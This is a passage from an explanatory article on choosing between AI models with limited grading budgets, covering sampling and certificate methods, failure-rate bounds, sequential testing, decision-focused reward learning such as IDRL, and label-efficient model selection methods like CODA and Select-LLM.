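In the running example, this makes a request with different answers 35 times as likely to be selected as one with the same answer. Requests with the same answer keep a small chance of selection because the weighted estimate depends on how common they are, and the team has to estimate that from the sample. A team that has already counted them can leave them out of the sample.

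The team can't know *c*(*x*) before grading, so Sawade and colleagues estimate it from the two models' own predicted probabilities. A poor estimate makes the method less efficient but, with enough grades, doesn't bias the result. If there are two possible labels and the team assumes they are equally likely, the rule is to sample evenly from the cases where the models disagree. For numerical predictions, the rule is to sample more often from cases where the models' predictions are far apart.

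In replays that compared two models on spam filtering and two regression tasks, the method found the better one with 70% to 90% fewer labels than random sampling. The simplified rules did almost as well. With 13 models for object recognition, the method needed about 70% fewer labels. Sawade and colleagues also swapped the two models' predictions at random, so that neither was better, and confirmed that the test produced no more false alarms than it should. These experiments used stored labels, so they don't show how the method works when graders are inconsistent.

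A team that handpicks requests without correcting for its choices loses this protection. Zhang and colleagues give the expected regret as δ × Φ(−√*n* × (δ + *b*)/σ), where Φ is again the area under the bell curve and *b* is the bias from the choice of requests. If the challenger leads by 2 points but the selection favors the incumbent by 3 points, collecting more grades makes the team more likely to choose the incumbent wrongly.

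### More than two candidates

With several candidates, the team also has to decide which to investigate. Madani, Lizotte and Greiner (2004), in *Active Model Selection*, treat each candidate as a coin with an unknown chance of heads. The team spends a fixed budget on flips, then chooses one coin for all future use. They proved that finding the best first flip is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their proof uses coins whose flips take up different amounts of the budget, and they left open whether the problem is still hard when all flips take up the same amount.

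Even with only two coins and one flip, the better coin to flip can be the one with the lower mean and the narrower uncertainty. Suppose a team's belief about the first coin is Beta(1,2), with a mean of 1/3, and its belief about the second is Beta(1,3), with a mean of 1/4. Flipping the first coin can't change the team's choice, because tails would only lower its mean to 1/4, which ties with the second. The team should flip the second coin, because heads would raise its mean to 2/5, above the first coin's 1/3.

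Madani and colleagues also proved that looking any fixed number of flips ahead, or flipping the coins in rotation, can produce regret arbitrarily many times larger than the best possible. In their experiments with equal costs and priors, the strategy that performed best was simply to keep flipping the same coin until it landed tails and then move on to the next.

Each flip in the coin problem tests one model, but a correct label for an image tests every classifier at once, and a stored correct answer to a question tests every model that answers it. The hardness proof therefore doesn't directly cover choosing which of these shared labels to collect.

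Theory can show the minimum number of grades any strategy needs, even if we can't find the best strategy. The standard result, from *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016), covers every procedure that picks the wrong option at most, say, 5% of the time, whatever the options' true qualities are. Such a procedure must collect enough evidence to rule out every alternative set of qualities in which a different option is best. The best plan spreads its grades across the options to gain evidence as quickly as possible against the alternative that is hardest to rule out. With normally distributed results, the required number again depends on the variance divided by the squared gap, added up over the options. The paper also gives a strategy whose average number of grades approaches this minimum as the permitted error rate approaches zero.

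Zhang and colleagues adapted the bound to labels that test every candidate at once. The same calculation applies to the two versions of the assistant. The hardest alternative to rule out is that graders prefer each version's answer on 25% of the requests where the answers differ, instead of 30% for one version and 20% for the other. Each comparison provides on average 0.0101 units of evidence against that alternative, and a 5% error limit requires 2.65 units. Any procedure that meets that limit therefore needs at least 263 comparisons on average, however it chooses them.

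With more candidates, the best allocation when gaps are small minimizes the largest ratio of variance to squared gap across all rivals. Adding an exact copy of a candidate requires no extra labels, because labels can't distinguish the two and don't need to. Adding a close rival can require many more labels.

These bounds apply to a team that can keep grading until it is confident enough. A team with exactly 300 queries instead has to make the chance of error as small as possible with those queries. *Open Problem* (2023) described finding an optimal method for that setting as an unsolved problem.

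### When "grade only where the models differ" is wrong

The calculations so far treat graded requests as a sample of future traffic and accept some chance of error. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, instead considers a fixed pool of cases and allows no error. A set of labels is a *certificate* if it determines which candidate wins on the whole pool, whatever the remaining labels are.

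After each label, Kuboyama's stopping test checks whether the labels read so far guarantee a winner. For each candidate and each rival, a program fills in the unread labels in the way that most favors the rival. If one candidate still beats every rival, labeling can stop. If none does, at least two outcomes are still possible, and more labels are needed. The test therefore stops labeling as soon as the winner is certain and no earlier, whatever order the labels are read in.

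Kuboyama applied it to two ways of scoring classifiers, accuracy and AUGRC. AUGRC is for classifiers that handle the cases they are confident about and pass the rest to someone else. It is the share of all cases that the classifier both accepted and got wrong, averaged over every possible confidence cut-off. A confident mistake counts at almost every cut-off, while an unconfident one counts at only a few. A lower AUGRC is better.

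In one of Kuboyama's examples, classifiers A and B label four items as 0 or 1. A classifier loses 7 points for a mistake on the item it is most confident about, and 5, 3 and 1 points for mistakes on the next three. From most to least confident, A ranks the items 1, 2, 3, 4 and B ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. The table shows the possible difference between their scores as the correct labels come in.

| Label read | Predictions | True label | Possible values of A's score minus B's |
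|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | −6 to 6 |
| Item 3 | A: 1, B: 0 | 0 | −2 to 6 |
| Item 4 | A: 0, B: 1 | 0 | −2 to 2 |
| Item 1 | both 0 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Item 2 | both 0 | 0 | 2 |

After the first two labels, the classifiers are tied on accuracy, and the remaining labels can't change that. Each has made one mistake on the items where they disagree, and any mistake on items 1 and 2 will count equally against both. By AUGRC, either could still win. Both get item 1 wrong, but A is penalized 7 points and B only 5, because A was more confident. B's win is certain only after the fourth label, because a tie would go to A. Labels for items 1, 2 and 3 would have been enough, but nobody could have known that in advance.

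Kuboyama then made 108 comparisons, each among four or eight simple classifiers, across nine datasets. Revealing the label of every item on which at least two classifiers disagreed was enough to settle all 108 choices by accuracy, but none by AUGRC. These items made up about 21% of each pool on average.

Before reading any labels, Kuboyama could also use the predictions and confidence rankings to show that some budgets were too small. No method could have identified the AUGRC winner with certainty from 10% of the labels in any of the 108 comparisons, or from 20% in 96 of them. The smallest set of labels that would prove the winner averaged 56% to 57% of the pool, but Kuboyama could calculate it only with all the labels known. Practical methods needed more because they had to choose which items to label without knowing the labels. On the six datasets added after the first three, Kuboyama read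 about 80% of the pool before stopping with the best labeling order, and 95% with a random order.

These percentages are high partly because Kuboyama requires certainty. The number of grades needed in a random sample depends on the variance and the gap, and hardly at all on the size of a large pool. A certificate has to cover the worst case for every unread label, so the number of grades it needs tends to grow with the pool. Accepting a small loss also reduces the number needed. In ten comparisons of confidence scores for image classifiers, finding the exact winner took 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels, while finding a score within 0.0005 of the best took 50% to 67%.

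The finding about shared answers doesn't depend on that strictness, and it would matter to a company whose assistant answers when it is confident and otherwise hands the customer to an employee. Two versions of the assistant could write identical answers but differ in which ones they send to customers. A wrong answer counts against the version that would have sent it, and graders can find such answers only by looking at requests where both versions wrote the same answer.

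F1, a common score for detectors of, for example, spam or policy violations, breaks the rule for another reason. It equals twice the number of correct detections, divided by the number of real cases plus the number of items flagged. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of which are real cases. Two detectors both flag three items and both pass over four. Only the first flags the remaining three, of which just one is real.

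The labels on the disagreements are now known, but three real cases are still unidentified among the items on which the detectors agree. If both detectors missed all three, the first has an F1 of 0.20 and the second has 0. If both caught all three, the first has 0.80 and the second has 0.86, so the ranking reverses. The second is more accurate by one item in either case. The shared detections don't cancel in F1 because F1 divides them by a different total for each detector. If both flagged the same number of items, the disagreements alone would determine the ranking.

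This problem took far fewer labels to fix than the one with AUGRC. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues replayed 3,200 comparisons of classifiers on batches of 500 items. Labeling the items on which the classifiers disagreed took about 55 labels on average. Finding which classifier had the higher F1 took 121 in total, and choosing one guaranteed to be within 0.01 of the better score took 75.

Grading only the disagreements is therefore correct when the score adds up a result for each output and an output adds the same amount whichever model produced it. Accuracy, average ratings and pass rates all meet these conditions. A score does not meet them if the amount also depends on something that differs between the models, such as their confidence or the total number of items they flag.

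### Quality floors and rare failures

When the decision depends on a fixed floor, the relevant gap is between the model's quality and the floor. If the floor is a pass rate of 80% and the model's true rate is 90%, the team needs fewer than 100 random grades to have an 80% chance of showing that the model passes, with a 5% risk of approving a model exactly at the floor. If the true rate is 83%, the team needs about 1,000.

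For severe failures, the required failure rate is usually very low, and the team hopes to see no failures at all. If each random output fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean grades in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance first drops below 5% at 299 grades. A team that sees no failures in 299 random outputs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, so a budget of 300 grades is just enough.

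If people grade 299 outputs and find no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 grades with no failures. If one output fails, the 1% limit requires 473 grades instead of 299. Even a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half of what the company allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 grades without a failure.

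Evaluators can find more failures on the same budget by searching where failures are likely. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested this on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They had each model answer every prompt five times, then trained a program to rank the prompts that had produced no unsafe answer by risk. The program used each prompt's wording and its similarity to prompts that had produced unsafe answers. To check the ranking, they collected 150 more answers to each prompt.

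For Qwen 2.5 7B, 16% of the apparently safe prompts produced at least one unsafe answer in the longer run. Among the tenth that the program ranked as riskiest, 41% did, which is 2.54 times the rate. For Gemma 3n E4B the ratio was 1.87. An LLM judge graded the answers and agreed with one of the researchers on 80% of a sample of 200, so some of these failures are probably grading errors.

The 41% covers only prompts that the program selected because they looked risky, and a prompt counted as a failure if even one answer in 150 was unsafe, so the figure doesn't estimate how often users would meet a failure. Broadwater and Broadwater use the program's scores only to rank prompts, not as probabilities of failure. In the same experiment, Qwen's share of unsafe answers over all prompts was almost the same in the short run (7.50%) and the long run (7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least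 one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554. The short run was enough to estimate the rate of unsafe answers but missed about half of the prompts on which the model could fail.

Whether to search or sample depends on what would change the decision. If a single example of some failure would stop the release, targeted queries have higher decision value because they are more likely to find one. If the company tolerates the failure below a certain rate, it needs random grades, or a search that records each output's selection probability so the team can correct for it. A search that finds nothing is reassuring but can't by itself show that the rate is below 1%. If a team spent half of its 300 queries on a search and got 150 clean grades from the random half, it could say only that the rate is below about 2%.

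### Checking the results early

The sample sizes above assume that the team fixes the number of grades in advance and tests once. In practice, people look at results as they arrive and are tempted to stop as soon as the difference is significant. Each additional test raises the probability of a false alarm. If two versions are equally good and the team tests after every 30 of its 300 grades, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19% instead of 5%. With no limit on the number of grades, a false alarm is certain eventually.

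Sequential tests set a threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm across all of a team's checks combined. In one simple version, the team starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 whenever a grader prefers the challenger and by 0.8 whenever a grader prefers the incumbent, and leaves it unchanged after a tie. If the two models are equally good, the multipliers average out to 1, so the score doesn't rise on average, and the probability that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore check the score after every grade and declare the challenger better if it reaches 20.

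In the running example, graders prefer the challenger in 60% of the comparisons that aren't ties. The score then takes about 150 untied comparisons on average to reach 20, or about 300 comparisons in all if the team grades only requests with different answers. It will often take longer, so the team needs to decide beforehand what to do if the budget runs out first. The multipliers 1.2 and 0.8 are best for a 60% preference. If the true figure is different, the test is slower than it could be, but its limit on false alarms still holds.

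Kotawala applied sequential tests to public leaderboards, which add results continuously and so have no natural moment for a single test. These tests roughly doubled the difference needed for significance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, an ordinary test could not separate four of the nine pairs of neighboring models in the top ten, and the sequential test also failed to separate a fifth.

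Kuboyama's stopping test needs no such correction because a certificate holds whatever the remaining labels are, so it doesn't depend on chance. Looking early doesn't distort a Bayesian posterior either, so a team that stops when the next grades are worth less than they cost can check as often as it likes. But its conclusions are only as reliable as its prior, and this stopping rule doesn't limit how often the team would replace the incumbent with a challenger that is no better.

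## Experiments with simulated experts in reward learning

Researchers in reward learning, a field concerned with training robots and software agents, have directly tested whether queries should be chosen to help with a decision. An agent needs a reward function, which scores how good each situation is. People often know what they want but can't write it down as a function, so the agent queries an expert, who might rate a situation or say which of two clips of behavior is better. The agent fits a model of the reward to the answers, then finds a policy, or rule for acting, that does well according to the model. A policy's return is the total reward it is expected to collect.

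The experiments compare choosing queries to make the learned reward accurate everywhere with choosing them to make it accurate only where that helps the agent find a good policy. In nearly all of the experiments, a simulated expert answers the queries using a reward function hidden from the agent. The policies correspond to the candidate models in a deployment decision, a policy's return corresponds to a model's quality, and the expert's answers correspond to the grades.

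### How IDRL chooses a query

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called IDRL that pursues the second aim. The agent starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it after every answer. To choose a query, it takes four steps:

1. Sample several plausible reward functions from the current belief.
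2. Find a good policy for each one.
3. Take the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
4. Ask the query expected to give the most information about that difference.

The last two steps have these formulas:

- pair: (π₁, π₂) = argmax over π, π′ of H(G(π) − G(π′) | D)
- query: *q*\* = argmax over *q* of I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); *y* | D)

G(π) is the return of policy π, D is the set of answers so far, and *y* is the answer to *q*. H is entropy and I is information gain. After the last query, the agent trains a final policy on its average estimate of the reward.

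Lindner and colleagues considered instead choosing queries by how much they reveal about which policy is best. They rejected this because the agent would have to track a probability for every possible policy and would waste queries on distinguishing policies with nearly equal returns, as in the earlier example with three candidate models. IDRL skips a pair of policies if they are sure to have almost the same return, because there is little uncertainty about the difference.

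When the beliefs about rewards are normally distributed, so is the belief about the difference in return. Its entropy then depends only on its variance, and the formulas become simpler:

- pair: maximize Var[G(π) − G(π′) | D]
- query: minimize Var[G(π₁) − G(π₂) | D, *y*]

The variance equals *v*ᵀΣ*v*, where *v* lists how much more often one policy visits each situation than the other does, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the beliefs about the rewards. If both policies visit a situation equally often, its entry in *v* is zero, so uncertainty about its reward doesn't affect the variance.

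In the paper's example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. It can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Because the robot has only four moves and walls block some paths, only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only has to choose between the apple and the corn.

Suppose the agent's beliefs about the four ratings are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the person's ratings are exact. The difference between the routes then has a variance of 2. Rating the cherry or the pear leaves it at 2, and rating the apple or the corn cuts it to 1. Rating both the apple and the corn cuts it to 0, so two queries are enough to compare the routes. An agent trying to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods, because it is equally unsure about each.

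### Better policies from less accurate rewards

The gains were largest for two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated clips of movement. The table gives the average regret after 20 queries, in units of the environment's reward.

| Method | Swimmer-Corridor | Ant-Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (random) sampling | 11.8 | 15 |
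| Information gain on the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

The standard errors are about 1 or less, so chance can't explain the gap between the full version of IDRL and the other two methods. IDRL first asked about clips near the robot's starting point, then moved down the corridor as the policy improved. The other methods asked about the whole corridor throughout. The hidden reward was a weighted sum of 39 features, far too many to estimate accurately from 20 ratings, so it mattered a lot which features the agent learned about.

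In Driver, a simulated car shares a three-lane highway with another car. IDRL again found better policies with fewer queries, but its lead over choosing queries by information gain on the reward was small. The reward had only four features and a constant, so an agent that tries to learn all of it probably wastes few queries.

Lindner and colleagues also built a version that uses neural networks and ran it on eight standard robot-control tasks, with 1,400 simulated comparisons in each. On average, it learned faster than the alternatives. It was clearly ahead on a one-legged hopper, about level on a two-legged walker, and worse than uniform sampling on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, a running robot. The researchers had tuned the method's settings only on HalfCheetah, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the worse result there. They suspect that much of the variation came from which clips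 were available to ask about.

IDRL also needs much more computation. A run in either corridor took about 40 hours, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the other methods. Most of the extra computation went into retraining the candidate policies. Training them only once cut the time to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, and regret was still lower than with either alternative.

In three small test environments, IDRL produced better policies than the other methods, even though its reward model was usually less accurate than theirs when averaged over every situation.

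### Earlier rules for choosing queries

Volume removal, an older rule, picks the query expected to eliminate the most reward functions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a useless query gets the top score. The score is the expected value of 1 − P, where P is the probability that a person with given preferences would give the answer received. With two options, the score can't exceed ½, and it reaches ½ when the person is equally likely to pick either, as when both options are the same clip. The rule had worked in practice because the search for the top-scoring query usually stopped at a useful one with a lower score.

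Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain on the reward, which is the agent's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the person's uncertainty in giving it. For two identical clips, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The rule favors queries that the person finds easy to answer but whose answers the agent can't predict. It still treats every part of the reward function as worth learning, which is why it did badly in the corridors.

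They also proposed subtracting a cost from each query's information gain and stopping when no query's gain exceeds its cost. Their proof that this is optimal compares stopping with asking a fixed list of further queries. An agent that can choose whether to ask another query after seeing each answer should sometimes continue past that point. If it is 99% sure which of two options is better, an answer that is right 80% of the time provides 0.012 bits on average. But if that answer favors the other option, the next one provides 0.044 bits on average. At a cost equivalent to 0.013 bits per query, the agent should ask the first query and continue only if the answer favors the other option. The proposed rule would stop it too early because it looks only one query ahead, as in the earlier pass-or-fail example.

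Expected policy divergence selects the query expected to change the current policy most, but a large change in behavior may improve return only slightly. The agent also has to find a new policy for every query it considers. Lindner and colleagues found that this required too much computation in their larger environments, and IDRL did better than expected policy divergence in small ones.

The closest predecessor is maximum regret, from Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*. It compares two policies that are each best under some plausible reward function but do badly under the other's. The score for a pair is:

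- P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂) × (regret of policy 1 if *w*₂ is true + regret of policy 2 if *w*₁ is true)

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two sets of reward weights. In a simulated delivery task with 19 weights, this rule found the best path in nearly all trials after five queries. When queries were chosen for information gain on the reward, the average path was about 15% worse than the best one after eight queries. Both methods had learned the weights equally badly, so this rule improved only the choice of path. In the simpler driving task, the two methods performed about equally well by the end.

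Lindner and colleagues found that maximum regret performed worse than Wilde and colleagues had reported. They reimplemented the method without the original code and measured regret differently because some of their rewards were negative. They couldn't determine what caused the discrepancy. Maximum regret also works only with comparisons between complete runs of behavior, whereas IDRL can use ratings of single situations.

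### What later methods changed

Finding a good policy for each plausible reward function is the expensive part of IDRL. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid it by comparing the reward functions directly. The user chooses a measure *f* of how similarly two reward functions behave, for example whether they rank the same outputs in the same order. The agent then asks the query that maximizes:

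- E over answers of E over *w*, *w*′ of *f*(*w*, *w*′)

The weights *w* and *w*′ are two independent draws from the belief after the answer. Once all the plausible reward functions rank the outputs alike, they are behaviorally equivalent, and further queries have no value even if the weights are still uncertain. The user can also calculate *f* on outputs from the setting where the reward will be used, even when the queries come from a different setting.

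Ellis and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that learned from queries about a different arm, and on text. In the text experiment, the agent asked about Reddit answers to veterinary questions, and the researchers then checked its reward function on philosophy answers. In both experiments, their method beat choosing queries by information gain about the reward. The text was real, but the preferences were random weightings of features such as reading level and sentiment, so the result doesn't show that people's judgments of quality transfer between the two subjects.

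In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) asked the expert to demonstrate actions instead of rating them. They chose demonstrations to gain information about the regret of the agent's current policy. On a grid of 100 squares where the agent could start in only two places, this rule reached zero regret within 50 demonstrations, well ahead of a rule that chose them to gain information about the reward. It did so only when they weighted each square by how often the policy visited it. Without the weights, it did about as well as the other rule. A release team that ignored traffic shares could lose the benefit of a decision-focused method in the same way.

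They also proved an upper limit on the average number of demonstrations needed, the first guarantee of this kind for experts who make mistakes. The limit is far too high to help in planning how many demonstrations to collect. For an agent that has four possible moves on a grid of 64 squares, discounts the future by 10% a step and learns from a fairly erratic expert, the limit exceeds two trillion demonstrations if the agent must come within 0.1 of the best return with 90% probability. The proof therefore shows only that the method eventually succeeds, and evidence that it does so quickly has to come from the experiments.

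The newest work starts from a fixed collection of recorded behavior, which is closer to the position of a team that has already generated its outputs. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose the labels that most helped the agent learn a policy, without fitting a reward model. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) added a reward model. Their method, SURE, multiplies the model's uncertainty about a situation by a measure of how easily the agent can get from it to situations the agent currently values highly.

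Experiments compared SURE with uniform sampling and a version of IDRL adapted to recorded data. In the larger of two standard mazes, SURE needed 0.15% of the labels to get within 5% of the return achieved with all of them, while IDRL needed 0.64% and uniform sampling 2.88%. In HalfCheetah, the figures were 0.71%, 6.18% and 7.06%. But to reach 80% of the full return in HalfCheetah, IDRL needed more labels than uniform sampling (2.20% against 0.36%). HalfCheetah is also one of the tasks where the original IDRL did worse than uniform sampling. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva attribute the weakness to poor estimates of the candidate policies' returns, which can lead IDRL to use its queries on a difference that doesn't matter.

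### Using IDRL when the candidates are fixed

A team choosing between finished models can skip the first two steps of IDRL because it already has its candidates. Durmazkeser and colleagues' method for selecting language models also starts from fixed candidates. The team only has to find the most uncertain difference between two models and the grade that would reduce that uncertainty most. With two versions, normally distributed beliefs and equal grading costs, ranking grades by how much they reduce this uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by decision value, so IDRL would also start with stratum 3 in the three-stratum example.

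With three or more models, dropping the first two steps can mean selecting a model that is very unlikely to be the best. Suppose model A is expected to lead B by 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2, and to lead C by 20 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The third step would select C because the most uncertain difference involves C, even though C has only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being better than A. The original method would almost never make C a candidate, because every candidate has to be a good choice under some sampled reward function. A team can restore this protection by sampling plausible scores for all its models and considering only those that come first in at least one sample.

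The simulated experts are a larger obstacle to applying these results. Ellis and colleagues set theirs to answer in line with the hidden reward about 95% of the time. Two independent graders that reliable would agree on about 90% of comparisons, whereas the professionals who graded work for GDPval agreed on 71%. Human graders can also get tired or change their standards partway through, which simulated experts don't do.

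Some studies of this kind did use people, but they tested queries chosen for information gain about the reward. Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot. Participants found these queries easier than those chosen by volume removal, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the resulting behavior. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) predicted people's choices with 74% accuracy after queries chosen for information gain, compared with 62% after random ones. These studies show that well-chosen queries can work with people, but they don't compare learning the whole reward with learning only what a decision needs. The experiments that favored IDRL and maximum regret had no human graders.

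### When the next choice is different

The food-collecting robot made two fewer queries by skipping the cherry and the pear. If someone later removes a wall and the pear comes within reach, the robot will have no information about it. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL, which they designed for one environment, may not be the best way to learn a reward model for use in others.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes an assistant that buys flights. Its user, Alice, would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the assistant's reward function until it picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, from one set of options. She never has to mention overnight flights, because they don't affect that choice. The next time, the assistant buys a cheap overnight flight that she would have paid to avoid.

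Their remedy is to ask about options that nobody would choose from the current set. Alice might compare a $6 overnight flight with an $8 daytime one, both worse than the $7 nonstop. Her answer wouldn't change today's purchase but could change the next one. In simulations, they chose queries based on how much the answers would reveal about the true reward, and measured regret in new environments. This method did much better than an earlier one that learned only from Alice's final reward function.

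Concentrating on one decision doesn't always make the result less useful elsewhere. In a driving task, Wilde and colleagues found that the cost of the path chosen in one scenario was a good predictor of the cost of the paths chosen in new scenarios, with a correlation of 0.92. The error in the learned weights was a poor predictor, at 0.28. But in the delivery task, each weight applied to one area of the map, so what the robot learned about one area was of little use in another, and neither measure predicted performance on new routes.

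The same distinction matters to a company that releases a new version every month. If the challenger is better because it follows instructions more reliably everywhere, this month's grades will help the company judge similar changes later. They will help little if the challenger is better only on tax questions, since next month's version may differ on medical ones. If the company keeps the incumbent, it can reuse scores for the incumbent's answers, but comparisons with the rejected challenger will be much less useful.

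One way to reduce this drawback is to choose queries with several future decisions in mind. Lindner and colleagues suggest extending IDRL to a range of environments. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) generates new environments for its queries so that the learned reward works in more settings. A later version, *CRED* (2026), still selects queries for information about the reward weights, so not all researchers have adopted decision-focused rules.

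The two aims also differ less when the decision depends on nearly every part of the reward. Bajgar and colleagues ran a second experiment on a grid where the agent could start from any square. Seeking information about the reward and seeking information about regret produced equally good policies and equally accurate estimates of the reward in that experiment.

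## Replays that test choosing between models with few labels

Simulated experts can't show how a selection method copes with the mistakes that real models make. Replays can, because they use real models' outputs.

Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, tested classifiers this way, and Durmazkeser and colleagues adapted the procedure for language models. It has four steps:

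1. Draw a pool of items at random from a labeled dataset.
2. Score every candidate on the whole pool. The highest scorer counts as the best model.
3. Hide the labels, let each method reveal them one at a time, and record which model it would choose after each label.
4. Repeat with many new pools, and compare how many labels the methods need before they choose the best model in every pool.

In a replay, the best model is the one that scores highest on the stored labels, which may not be the best one for future users. Suppose one model is right 1 percentage point more often than another, and exactly one of the two is right on 20% of items. In a pool of 500 items, the worse model will score higher about 30% of the time, and a method that chooses it will be counted as correct.

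Requiring the right choice in every pool also gives the most influence to the hardest pools. The top two models in these pools tend to be nearly tied, so the last labels often decide between models when the choice hardly matters. Replays also reuse existing labels, so every label arrives immediately, costs the same and would be identical if requested again. A replay therefore can't show whether a method picks items that take people longer to grade or that graders disagree about.

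### Choosing a classifier by information gain

Okanovic and colleagues' method, Model Selector, starts by giving each classifier the same probability of being the best. It assumes that the best classifier gets any item wrong with probability ε. After each label, it multiplies a classifier's probability by 1 − ε if the classifier was right and by ε if it was wrong, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It next uses the classifiers' predictions to estimate how likely each possible label is for each unlabeled item. It then requests a label for the item with the largest expected reduction in the entropy of the classifiers' probabilities of being best.

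Setting ε to the best classifier's error rate usually makes each label count far too much. If that rate is 10%, a label that favors one classifier over another changes the odds between them by a factor of 9. Suppose classifier A is right on 90% of items and B on 88%, with A alone right on 6% and B alone right on 4%. A label that favors A should then change the odds by a factor of only 6/4, or 1.5, which corresponds to an ε of 0.4. Okanovic and colleagues also found that larger values worked better. They set ε without any labels, by first running the replay with the candidates' own predictions in place of true labels.

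In tests on 18 collections totaling more than 1,500 classifiers, Model Selector needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the best classifier. When any classifier within 1% of the best was acceptable, the median reduction was 43%, but Model Selector needed more labels than the strongest alternative on three collections. It did worst on Drift, a dataset that differed sharply from the classifiers' training data. The rehearsal for Drift set ε to 0.5, where labels no longer change the probabilities, so the method behaved like random sampling.

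CODA, from Kay and colleagues, also requests the label with the most information about which classifier is best, but it uses a more detailed estimate of how often each classifier assigns each predicted class to items of each true class. A label for one photo of a fox therefore changes CODA's estimates of how every classifier performs on all photos of foxes. Before any labels are collected, CODA forms its prior by provisionally treating the candidates' combined prediction for each item as correct.

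Kay and colleagues compared six methods on 26 tasks by their total regret over the first 100 labels. CODA had the lowest total on 18 tasks. More than half the time, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a classifier within 1% of the best. When the researchers removed the consensus prior, early regret rose significantly. When they kept the prior but replaced information gain with a simpler rule that queries the items candidates disagree on most, the results were sometimes better. Much of CODA's advantage thus seems to come from the prior, which is computed before the first label, and less from how it chooses items to label.

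CODA can also choose a poor model when the consensus is wrong. CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, has far more items in one class than the other, but CODA underestimated this imbalance. After about 70 labels, it selected a classifier that gives every sentence the same answer. CODA's total regret on CoLA was six times that of random sampling.

### From class labels to free text

Two text generators can differ in many ways on the same request, whereas classifiers simply agree or disagree on an item. *Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiffUse, a method for choosing between two text generators. It represents each output as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, subtracts one model's list from the other's, and groups requests where the models differ in similar ways. A grader then compares the two outputs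 for a representative request from each group. This avoids many comparisons of the same kind of difference, but it works for only two models at a time.

Select-LLM, from Durmazkeser and colleagues, handles any number of models. Its aim is the same as Model Selector's, but the exact information gain would require a sum over every possible correct answer, which is impossible for free text. The researchers simplify it in three steps. They approximate the gain by squared differences between how likely each pair of models makes each possible answer, then replace those likelihoods with scores for how similar an answer is to each model's output. Finally, they replace the average over possible answers with the dissimilarity of the two outputs themselves. What remains is a short rule:

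- next request: minimize the sum over all *j* and *k* of *P*ⱼ × *P*ₖ × *s*(output of *j*, output of *k*)

*P*ⱼ is the current probability that model *j* is the best, and *s* is the similarity of two outputs, from 0 to 1. The rule picks the request on which the outputs of the models most likely to be best differ most.

Suppose models A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and there are two requests to choose from. The weighted sum includes each model's similarity to itself, which is 1.

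| | A and B | A and C | B and C | Average similarity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Request 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Select-LLM chooses request 2 because it separates A from B. The three models disagree more on request 1, but most of that disagreement involves C, which is probably not the best model. If all three were equally likely to be the best, Select-LLM would choose request 1.

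Someone then writes a correct answer to request 2, called a reference answer. The method multiplies each model's probability by exp(*s*/τ), where *s* is now the similarity between that model's output and the reference answer, and τ controls how fast the probabilities change. If the similarities are 0.8 for A and C and 0.3 for B, and τ is 0.5, the probabilities become 67% for A, 20% for B and 13% for C.

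In replays on 23 datasets with 156 models, Select-LLM found the best model with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer reference answers than the strongest alternative on each dataset. When the goal was a model within 1% of the best, the median reduction was 38%. The strongest alternative was usually a rule that picks the requests on which the models agree least, without weighting by each model's chance of being the best. On six datasets, that rule did better than Select-LLM for at most the first 16% of the budget.

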